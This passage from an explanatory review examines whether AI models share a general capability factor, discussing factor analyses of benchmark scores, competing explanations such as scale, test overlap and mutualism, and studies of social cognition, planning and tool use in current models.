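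The clusters are also unstable. Krakauer repeated the analysis for two periods, with seven models in each. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.13 among those from April to September 2024. The negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77.

Krakauer's significance test could not have detected a second component, even if one reflected a real difference between models. The test keeps a component only if it is larger than random data would usually produce, and for the second component that threshold was 1.48. On standardised scores from five tests, the components' sizes add up to about 5. The first was 4.50, so all the others together came to about 0.5.

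### Is the general factor getting weaker?

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a rise and fall over time. To measure this, the paper divides the models into four periods and uses four tests, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
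| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to specialisation, as developers began to build models for long reasoning, code and tool use. The 64% figure is almost worthless as evidence, because by a rough calculation, random scores for four models on four tests would also give a first component of about 60%. Krakauer calls the result for this period descriptive and does not test its significance.

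The decline between the two middle periods rests on more data. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the whole drop to models becoming more different from one another, but the tests were also becoming too easy, as the average score rose from 59% to 80%. Scores near the top of a test vary little, so chance makes up more of the variation, and correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

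Krakauer also reports that the general factor changed direction, meaning that the relative weights of the tests shifted. Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the weights by 6.4 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean an unrelated component. Removing it from the full sample rotates them by 5.6 degrees, so one unusual model is enough to account for the change. When Krakauer adds models one by one instead of separating the periods, the first component on the four tests always explains at least 90% of the variance.

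### Removing the effect of release date

To remove the correlation that comes from newer models being better at everything, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other tests falling within that range.

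All ten correlations among the five tests stayed positive. The paper reports that their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and that the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. However, the 0.82 seems to come from a wider set of eight tests. For these five, a first component that explains 90% of the variance with nearly equal weights implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the average probably fell by more than the paper reports.

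The result is similar in Zhu's larger and more recent sample. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor, and removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu's rule still kept only one factor. The percentages for the two samples are calculated differently, but in both, most of the general factor remains after accounting for when models were released.

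### Four abilities instead of one

A September 2026 extension of the ECI gives each model four ability scores instead of one. It also includes people, grouped into levels from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale cannot fit both people and models, because average adults are nearly perfect at some visual puzzles and close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

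The four axes take their names from the benchmarks most closely tied to them:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from questions in biology, chemistry and physics and from FrontierMath;
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software engineering and remote freelance work;
- legacy question answering, from older tests that most models now find easy.

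The expected score on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the abilities:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights on them, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing. All the weights are positive, so greater ability never lowers a score.

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six per test-taker, and many different sets of axes fit them equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation settled on two different sets. The analysts then required expert groups to be at least as good as less expert ones on every ability, but the runs still disagreed. They agreed on a single set only after the analysts added a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed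 even with both assumptions.

In the final version, four of the ten runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis. As a result, the estimated dates at which AI would overtake some human groups shifted by months or years, but the positions of the leading models did not change.

The four-axis version predicts left-out scores far better than a single ability does. Much of that advantage probably comes from including people, whose scores fit a single scale badly, so it is weaker evidence of differences among models. The legacy axis also partly reflects missing data, because nobody had run its most typical tests on the leading models.

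The formula lets a strong ability compensate for a weak one. The analysts also tried a weakest-link version, which calculates a separate success rate for each ability and multiplies them. If a task needs two abilities and the separate rates are 90% and 10%, multiplying gives 9%, whereas adding the two abilities inside the formula gives 50%. The calculation for the weakest-link version never converged. A mixture of the two approaches worked only under heavy constraints, and its predictions were worse.

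This failure is weak evidence that strengths compensate for weaknesses, because six scores per test-taker contain little information about how abilities combine. A benchmark score is also an average over many questions. If some questions need mostly one ability and others mostly another, the average will make strengths appear to compensate for weaknesses, even when performance on each question is limited by the test-taker's weakest relevant ability.

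### Differences between academic subjects

More data are available for academic subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed 4,272 open models' answers to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. They estimated each model's ability in every subject and a general trait, which is the set of model scores closest on average to the scores in all the subjects. They pulled each subject's estimates towards the general trait and used cross-validation to choose how strongly.

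For most subjects, the ranking of models was almost the same as the general ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.99 for professional psychology, nutrition and philosophy. Mathematics and physics differed most:

| Subject | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| College physics | 0.928 |
| High school physics | 0.906 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
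| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Quantitative ability therefore seems to vary partly on its own, although the figure for college mathematics may exaggerate this. Many of the mathematics questions were too hard for these models, and guessing among four options adds noise to the ranking. Global facts, which is not a quantitative subject, also has a low correlation.

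The number of models is also misleading. Xie and colleagues note that about 98% are community variants of a few base models. One series holds 17 of the top 20 places in their ranking, and users of the leaderboard had already questioned its results. If the creators of a few popular variants trained them heavily on mathematics, or on the test questions themselves, the effects could appear in hundreds of copies and look like a general feature of language models.

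### Differences created by training

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It estimated a general factor and, for each benchmark, a separate factor for what its questions shared beyond the general one. Model size had a strong and stable effect on the general factor. It also raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but had little effect on the other benchmark-specific factors.

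Instruction tuning raised the factor specific to following instructions by 1.82 units and lowered the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, by 1.03. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size raised the general factor by 1.05. The gain in following instructions was almost the same whichever questions the researchers sampled, but the loss on MuSR varied much more. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction tuning had also been associated with both gains and losses.

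A factor called "reasoning" may not measure reasoning, even when the statistical model that includes it fits well. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted their models again, the more flexible ones still fitted well. Questions from different benchmarks evidently share features, such as an answer format, that have little to do with the skills the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

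### Which differences recur

The number of dimensions is the least reliable result, because it depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, by Zhu's account, found eight factors. One of their criteria kept every component that captures more variance than a single test contributes, but even random scores produce several components of that size. A stricter rule, which keeps only components larger than those found in random data, left one factor in both Zhu's sample and that of Haznitrama and colleagues.

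The choice of tests matters at least as much. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks that psychologists designed for people. The first component captured only 39% of the variance, about half its share on standard benchmarks, and two dimensions explained more variance than random data would produce. Tasks that measure the same ability in people correlated no more closely in the models than unrelated tasks did. The correlation among working-memory tasks was 0.08 in models and 0.32 in people. The models' scores were highly repeatable, so noise does not explain the difference.

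Performance on agentic tasks is the best-supported candidate for a lasting difference between models. Agentic tasks separate from other tasks in Epoch's second component, Zhu's three factors and the four-axis index, although these analyses use different models, statistical methods and ways of handling missing scores. The evidence is not fully independent, because Epoch's data and the four-axis index share many benchmarks. In addition, no second factor passed Zhu's test. The evidence also doesn't identify the ability responsible, which could be planning, accurate tool calls or recovery from mistakes.

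Mathematics and physics also separate from other abilities in more than one analysis, but the groupings differ. Research-level mathematics goes with vision in Epoch's component, competition mathematics goes with graduate science in Krakauer's, and FrontierMath shares an axis with biology and chemistry in the four-axis index. Only the study of MMLU subjects separates quantitative ability from the rest of academic knowledge, and it relies mostly on variants of a few older models. The contrast between reasoning and execution has the weakest support, since it comes from 19 models and much of it could be due to a difference in difficulty.

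## Why do scores on different tests rise together?

Spearman thought that people's test scores rise together because of one fundamental function. There are more possible explanations for AI models, because developers decide how large a model is, what it learns from and which skills to work on. Several could be partly true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
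|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Models that improve on familiar tests also improve on tasks that nobody trained them for |
| Training scale | Correlations almost disappear among models of equal scale |
| Overlapping training data | Correlations shrink once every model has had the same practice for each test |
| Separate work on many skills | Skills that developers neglect stay flat while others improve |
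| Shared demands | Two tests correlate more closely the more they require the same things |
| Abilities that strengthen one another | Correlations start low and grow during training |

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI simplifies the dispute to two hypothetical worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores therefore look roughly the same in both worlds.

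DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. By contrast, early large language models learned to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Burnham counts Claude models' strength at agentic tasks as slight evidence for the contingent world, because that strength did not come with exceptional results in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better at software engineering than their general level predicts. In mathematics, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index, closer than earlier versions did. If Anthropic closed the gap by working specifically on mathematics, that also fits the contingent view, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it did.

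Burnham considers developers' spending stronger evidence. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where AI models practise using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Developers would have little reason to pay for skills one at a time if a single ability drove them all. Burnham concedes that this training may still generalise well, in which case paying for spreadsheet practice would improve other skills too.

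Some newer results suggest that it does generalise. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch. The models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in popular ones. The article also suggests that a deep factor might be the length of text over which a system can keep its reasoning coherent.

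### Tests that overlap

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without a general ability. In Thomson's sampling model, the mind contains many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that every bond in the model is equally likely to be drawn. Two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same bonds.

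Suppose there are N elements, which vary independently and equally from one test-taker to the next. Each test draws at random on a share p of them, and the score is their sum. The variance of a test is then proportional to pN, the number of elements it draws on. Two tests have p²N elements in common on average, and their covariance is proportional to that number. The expected correlation is therefore

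r = p²N / pN = p

With 1,000 elements and p = 0.6, each test draws on 600 elements and any two tests share about 360, so the tests correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. A single factor would account for about 60% of the variance in a battery of such tests, even though no element is more important than any other.

The tests need not draw on equal shares. If one test draws on a share p₁ and another on a share p₂, the expected correlation between them is √p₁ × √p₂. A one-factor model with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ predicts the same correlation. Factor analysis would therefore fit these data well and give the broadest tests the highest loadings. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017), this is the most obvious reason Raven's matrices, which take several abilities to solve, have such high loadings in human data.

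Critics of the sampling model point out that some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards also often correlate only modestly, though the tasks are plainly related. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. They also think some overlap is inevitable, because it is probably impossible to make a test that measures only one thing.

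Language models' scores correlate so strongly that random overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to draw on 73% of all the elements, which is a lot for tests as different as mathematics and reading. Still, almost every benchmark requires a model to understand a question and answer in the right format. Benchmarks also require capabilities that their designers did not intend to test. The ADeLe Team graded how much each question requires each of 18 capabilities, compared the results for 14 benchmarks with what the benchmarks were supposed to measure, and gave nine of them a validity of 0%.

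In the sampling model, the general factor summarises test scores but does not cause them. Van der Maas and colleagues explain the difference by comparing thermometers with an economic index. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises many figures, but a high index does not make companies prosper.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

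Mutualism, an explanation that van der Maas and colleagues developed themselves, borrows its mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another. Each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities help it along. The growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

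xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If vocabulary and reasoning raise each other with a strength of 0.25, a child whose separate limits are 100 and 60 ends up at about 123 and 91, which narrows the gap from 40 points to 32. If the two limits vary equally across children and are uncorrelated, the final levels still correlate at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²), or 0.47, which is about the average correlation between human ability tests.

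Under mutualism, the help that abilities give each other can be weak, and some interactions can be negative. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that mutualism implies correlations should be lower in young children and grow, whereas the general factor in people is stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that the objection rests on a false premise.

Capabilities may strengthen one another during training. A model that gets better at following long sentences might learn more from science textbooks, and the science it learns might help it follow later ones. If so, the capabilities would correlate across models even if developers had made unrelated choices about each. Scores from finished models cannot confirm that this happens.

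In a related theory by William Dickens, a child who plays basketball well gets better coaching, which improves the child's play further, and such effects can spread from one skill to another. Similarly, revenue from an AI model that is good at coding can pay for work on its successor's mathematics. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly as long as growth and investment let developers pay for it. Scores would then rise together because the company funds work on many capabilities, even if no capability inside the model improved another.

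### Training scale as a common cause

Language models get smoothly better at predicting text as their parameters, training data and computation grow together. Researchers describe this pattern with neural scaling laws. Scale is therefore an obvious candidate for a common cause of rising scores on different tests.

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues connected scaling laws with the principal components of benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford, describes their method, known as observational scaling laws. They collected scores for 77 models on 7 benchmarks and treated the first three components as capabilities. Together these captured 96.7% of the variance, with about 80% in the first. Each capability then depended on the computation used in training:

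capability = t × log(computation) + v

Each model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, has its own t and v, so two families can get different capabilities from the same amount of computation. Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from these capabilities, using only results from weaker models. They could predict some abilities that other researchers had thought appeared suddenly at a certain size, and their predictions were better than those based on computation or parameter count alone. Scale strongly influenced those models' scores, but it didn't account for differences between families.

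Kearns tested whether the general factor only reflects model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted the score from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48. If size were the only common cause, it should have fallen almost to zero.

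The study's main analysis compares ways of extracting five factors from the same scores. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then introduced the "structured capabilities model", which lets size influence every factor and relates the factors to the scores by S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. This method produced two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%, instead of a single dominant factor. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artefact of model size.

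The results do not support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the curves but without size, and it split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size made hardly any difference, so the curves must have broken up the dominant factor. The model's factors can also correlate, so a general dimension can remain in those correlations, as it did in the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found.

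Kearns also checked the predictions for tasks left out of the analysis. The structured model was more accurate than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the scaling laws. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

In the earlier studies, too, model size explained only part of the main factor. It accounted for 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and about half in Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the correlation that remains after removing size may therefore still be due to scale. Most of the general factor also remained when Krakauer removed the effect of release date, which partly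 tracks the growth of training runs.

### Practice for the tests

Language models learn from much of the same public text, and some developers add material that resembles the benchmarks. A model trained on more of this benchmark-like material could score higher on many tests without being more capable at anything else. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders cannot directly measure the overlap between training data and tests because they do not have the training data, and urge developers to report it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may look better than another only because it trained more on the kind of task in the test. They propose giving every model the same training on that kind of task before testing it.

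Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without practice, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on 76% of pairs on average. With equal practice, it rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Unequal practice had been lowering the agreement between benchmarks. If overlapping data explained that agreement, equal practice should have reduced it.

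After practice, the whole table of scores was close to rank one. In a rank-one table, each score is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark, so a single number is enough to describe each model.

The practice need not teach much new material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used one example from each benchmark, then applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the remaining questions. Model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more alike.

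These results count against the contingent view. If models differed mainly in how much work had gone into each skill, evening out their preparation should have removed much of the correlation between scores. But brief practice cannot make up for long specialised training, or for differences in the general text that models first learned from. A model trained on more or better text keeps that advantage on every test, so training data could still be a common cause.

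### How the range of models affects correlations

A narrow sample weakens correlations, as Spearman noted of university students, and a formula shows by how much. Suppose that a test correlates at r with general capability across all models, and that a researcher then studies a narrower group, in which the spread of general capability is only a fraction u of what it was. If everything else that affects the score varies as much as before, the correlation becomes

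r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The numerator shrinks with the spread of general capability. Under the square root, 1 − r² is the variance from everything else, which stays the same and so makes up more of the total. If the correlation is 0.90, halving the spread gives 0.45 / √(0.19 + 0.2025), or about 0.72. The effect on the correlation between two such tests is even larger, if general capability is all they share:

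| Spread of general capability | Correlation of each test with general capability | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Most published samples cover several years of releases or a wide range of model sizes. Epoch AI thinks this breadth partly explains the high correlations for METR's time horizons and for FrontierMath, on which current models differ. The correlations are correct for the full range of models, but they are probably much weaker among this year's best few.

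The ADeLe Team notes that factor analysis cannot detect a capability that all the models in a sample share, or all lack, because it creates no differences between their scores. A factor can therefore appear or vanish as new models come out, even if capabilities still depend on one another in the same way.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Collecting more of the usual correlations between test scores will not show which explanation is correct. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that a mutualism model in which all abilities help one another equally implies exactly the same correlations as a single general ability with equal loadings. Thomson's model can also produce these correlations.

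Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not trained on, then checking whether scores on it follow general capability. If they did not, that would support the contingent view. But nobody outside the AI companies knows what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known new ones may be a biased selection.

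Epoch AI has since built two benchmarks that come close to this proposal. In *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), models must find the best move in each of 100 positions from a game whose identity is secret, so that developers cannot prepare for it. Models have improved at these puzzles, though probably no one trained them on the game. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game repeatedly and take notes between games. The first models tested stayed well below expert level and hardly learned from experience. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median human player.

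Progress on both counts against the idea that models improve only at what developers target. Neither game is entirely foreign to the models, however. The secret game is a variant of a well-known one, with puzzles much like chess puzzles, and developers already train models for long tasks that involve tools and notes. Success would also fit scale, shared demands or mutualism as well as it fits a single ability, so separating those requires other evidence:

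- For scale, researchers could compare models trained with the same number of parameters and the same amount of text. Any correlation that remained would need another cause.
- If shared demands are the main cause, the pairs of benchmarks that require the most similar capabilities should correlate most closely. Grading individual questions, as the ADeLe Team does, makes this possible to check.
- Mutualism could be tested by following many models through training, since correlations should be low at first and then grow. A single ability should produce them from the start.

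The most direct way to test why scores rise together would be to train one skill on its own. At least some of the other skills would improve if abilities strengthen one another, but none would if the skills only happen to occur together.

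## Do tool use, planning and social modelling go together in current systems?

Most of the correlations reported so far come from tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. There is much less evidence on tool use, planning and social modelling, and no study seems to have measured all three in many systems. The closest is an August 2026 study by Prunty and colleagues, which estimates eight capabilities for six models. All six had higher levels in social cognition than in planning, but the gap varied widely, and some pairs of models had opposite strengths.

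### Rating what a question demands

The ADeLe method mentioned earlier rates every question in a benchmark separately to find out which capabilities the benchmark tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, whose name is short for "annotated demand levels". Each of its 18 rubrics is a scale with examples at every level, from 0 (the question does not need the capability) to 5 or above (the question needs a great deal of it). In the classic false-belief story, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she does not know that Anne has moved it. A question about where Sally will look might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

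A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's level on every scale. To illustrate how these profiles can be used, they describe a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four capabilities, and a question that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second capability is too low. Someone comparing only averages would expect it to succeed, since its average level is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

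Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to the basic cognitive skills that people use at work. They took almost 20,000 questions from 22 benchmarks, including PlanBench, which tests planning, and FANToM, which tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation that some characters partly miss. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every question's demands on 18 capabilities from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

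The raters agreed more about theory of mind (rank correlation 0.81) than about planning (0.53). The correlation was about zero for prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one had planned, so the researchers dropped it, along with attention and inhibitory control.

Hard questions also tend to need several capabilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one a model lacked when it failed. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged capabilities whose demands rose and fell together across questions, which left eight. Three of them matter most here:

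- social cognition, which combines theory of mind with recognising emotions;
- action planning and simulation, which combines planning with imagining future scenarios, spatial reasoning and remembering learned procedures;
- instrumental reasoning, which combines understanding causes with recognising what role an object, person or piece of information could play in reaching a goal.

A low planning level in this study could therefore reflect poor spatial reasoning, even in a model that is good at ordering steps.

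### From answers to capability levels

For each capability that a question needs, the method subtracts the demand from the model's level. The result is a margin m, which is positive if the model has more than enough of the capability. The margins then combine into one number, z, which determines the probability of a correct answer:

z = α − ln[(e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m_K)) / K]

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

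Here K is the number of capabilities the question needs, and α is a constant shared by all the models. The smallest margin influences the result most, but the others also affect it, so the formula lies between a simple average and a weakest-link rule.

Suppose that a question demands level 3 in planning, level 2 in social cognition and nothing else, and that α is zero. Gemini 3 Flash's estimated levels are 2.37 in planning and 4.18 in social cognition, so its margins are −0.63 and 2.18. The formula gives it a 50% chance of success, compared with 68% if the margins were averaged and 35% if only the lower one were used. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose levels are 4.25 and 4.79, the formula gives 85%.

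In practice, the researchers work backwards from the questions each model answered correctly. They use a Bayesian method to estimate the levels that best explain the pattern, with a range of uncertainty for each.

To choose the formula, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 artificial systems with known capability levels and checked how well the method recovered those levels. The correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.86 for planning, 0.82 for social cognition and 0.76 for instrumental reasoning. But the artificial systems followed the same formula that the method assumes, and the researchers acknowledge that the check cannot establish whether real models combine their capabilities in this way.

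### Six capability profiles

These are the estimated levels for the three capabilities:

| Model | Social cognition | Action planning | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.79 | 4.25 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.18 | 2.37 | 1.32 |
| o4-mini | 4.42 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.18 | 0.03 | 2.05 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.59 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.32 | 2.31 | −0.51 |
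| Average | 4.08 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

The models differ most in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.25 and the next model scores 2.37. In social cognition, five of the six models score within about 0.6 of one another.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash have the same level of social cognition but differ by more than two points in planning. GPT-4o-mini is 1.59 points ahead of GPT-5-nano in social cognition but 1.31 points behind it in planning, and both differences are well outside the uncertainty of the estimates. Social cognition and planning can therefore vary separately, at least as this study measures them.

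The six models in the table are too few to show whether these abilities usually occur together. Their levels give a correlation of 0.44 between social cognition and planning, −0.30 between planning and instrumental reasoning, and −0.03 between social cognition and instrumental reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 runs from about −0.58 to 0.92, which includes both zero and the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found for ordinary benchmarks. Leaving out GPT-5-nano raises the correlation between social cognition and planning to 0.79, and leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro instead lowers it to 0.15.

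The sample is narrow as well as small. All six models come from Google or OpenAI, and most are small or inexpensive versions. Planning and instrumental reasoning were also hard to separate from other capabilities with this method, because over 90% of the questions needed some of each.

### Are the models better at social modelling than at planning?

The average levels of 4.08 in social cognition and 1.99 in planning are not strictly comparable, because Prunty and colleagues defined the levels within each capability, and level 4 in one is not necessarily as hard to reach as level 4 in another. The percentages of correct answers are much closer together. The models correctly answered 65.2% of the questions that needed social cognition, 57.3% of those that needed planning and 56.8% of those that needed instrumental reasoning.

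The ratings probably account for much of the contrast. Of the questions that needed any planning, 54% were at level 1, compared with 22% of those that needed social cognition. A model that answered the same percentage of each correctly would therefore be credited with meeting higher demands in social cognition than in planning. Only about 2% of the social questions reached level 4 and none reached level 5, so the estimates above 4 come largely from success on easier questions.

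The gap between social cognition and planning scores varies between models, and this variation is more informative than the average gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.54 points higher in social cognition than in planning, and GPT-4o-mini scores 4.15 points higher. If the social cognition scale were too generous by a fixed amount, correcting it would lower both gaps equally and leave them 3.61 points apart. The two models therefore cannot both be equally good at social cognition and planning, whatever the size of the correction.

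### Tool use is not the same as reasoning about objects

In animals, instrumental reasoning is closely related to tool use, because an animal has to discover what an object can do. An AI agent usually gets a written description of each tool, such as a search engine, so it does not have to work out what the tool is for. Prunty and colleagues similarly argue that clear specifications reduce the need to recognise possible uses, and that software that keeps track of hidden objects can make up for a model's failure to track them.

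Calling software also requires skills such as choosing the right function, giving it valid inputs and noticing when it has failed. The harness, the software around the model, also affects the result. Prunty and colleagues tested models without tools, mostly on short written questions. A model with a low level of instrumental reasoning in their study could still be a good agent.

The best evidence on tool use comes from the agentic benchmarks discussed earlier. Scores on them closely follow the general factor, but the extended ECI also has a separate agentic axis. Tool use therefore seems to rise with general capability but vary partly independently of it. However, these benchmarks do not separate tool use from planning.

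Recent results on Epoch AI's board-game benchmark indicate that planning over long tasks has also improved since many of the models in the table came out. No published analysis seems to compare such results with the same models' scores on social tests.

### Does training for reasoning help social modelling?

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. If this training also improved social modelling, that would be evidence of a link between reasoning and social modelling.

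Zhou and colleagues found higher levels of mind modelling in reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and called the result "perhaps surprising". Two papers from early 2026 reach different conclusions from each other.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three benchmarks. HiToM asks about nested beliefs (what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep) in stories where some characters deceive others. ToMATO asks what speakers in a conversation believe, want or feel. ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states in short scenarios. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the reasoning model scored in each pair:

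| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed. The Qwen pairs best isolate the effect of reasoning, because each pair is the same model with reasoning switched on or off, while the OpenAI models also differ in size and training.

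Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning itself harms performance on theory-of-mind tasks. On the HiToM benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

However, the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or word fragments (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English), wherever they could adjust the setting. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. Harder questions also produce longer responses, which would link length to failure even if the extra reasoning did no damage. In another experiment, a moderate amount of reasoning evidently helped. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1%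 with its usual reasoning and 55.8% with none.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) used much smaller tests in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave stories from psychology to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and tested Claude with reasoning on and off. Claude answered every version of the Sally and Anne story correctly in both modes, so reasoning had no room to improve its score. On stories with several layers of belief, it scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

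Reasoning made a larger difference on 14 new questions that altered familiar stories to mislead models. Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without. None of the models reliably solved the versions with a transparent container or with an object left on top of a container instead of inside it. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent container, and the others got none. Earlier models had made the same mistake with the transparent popcorn bag.

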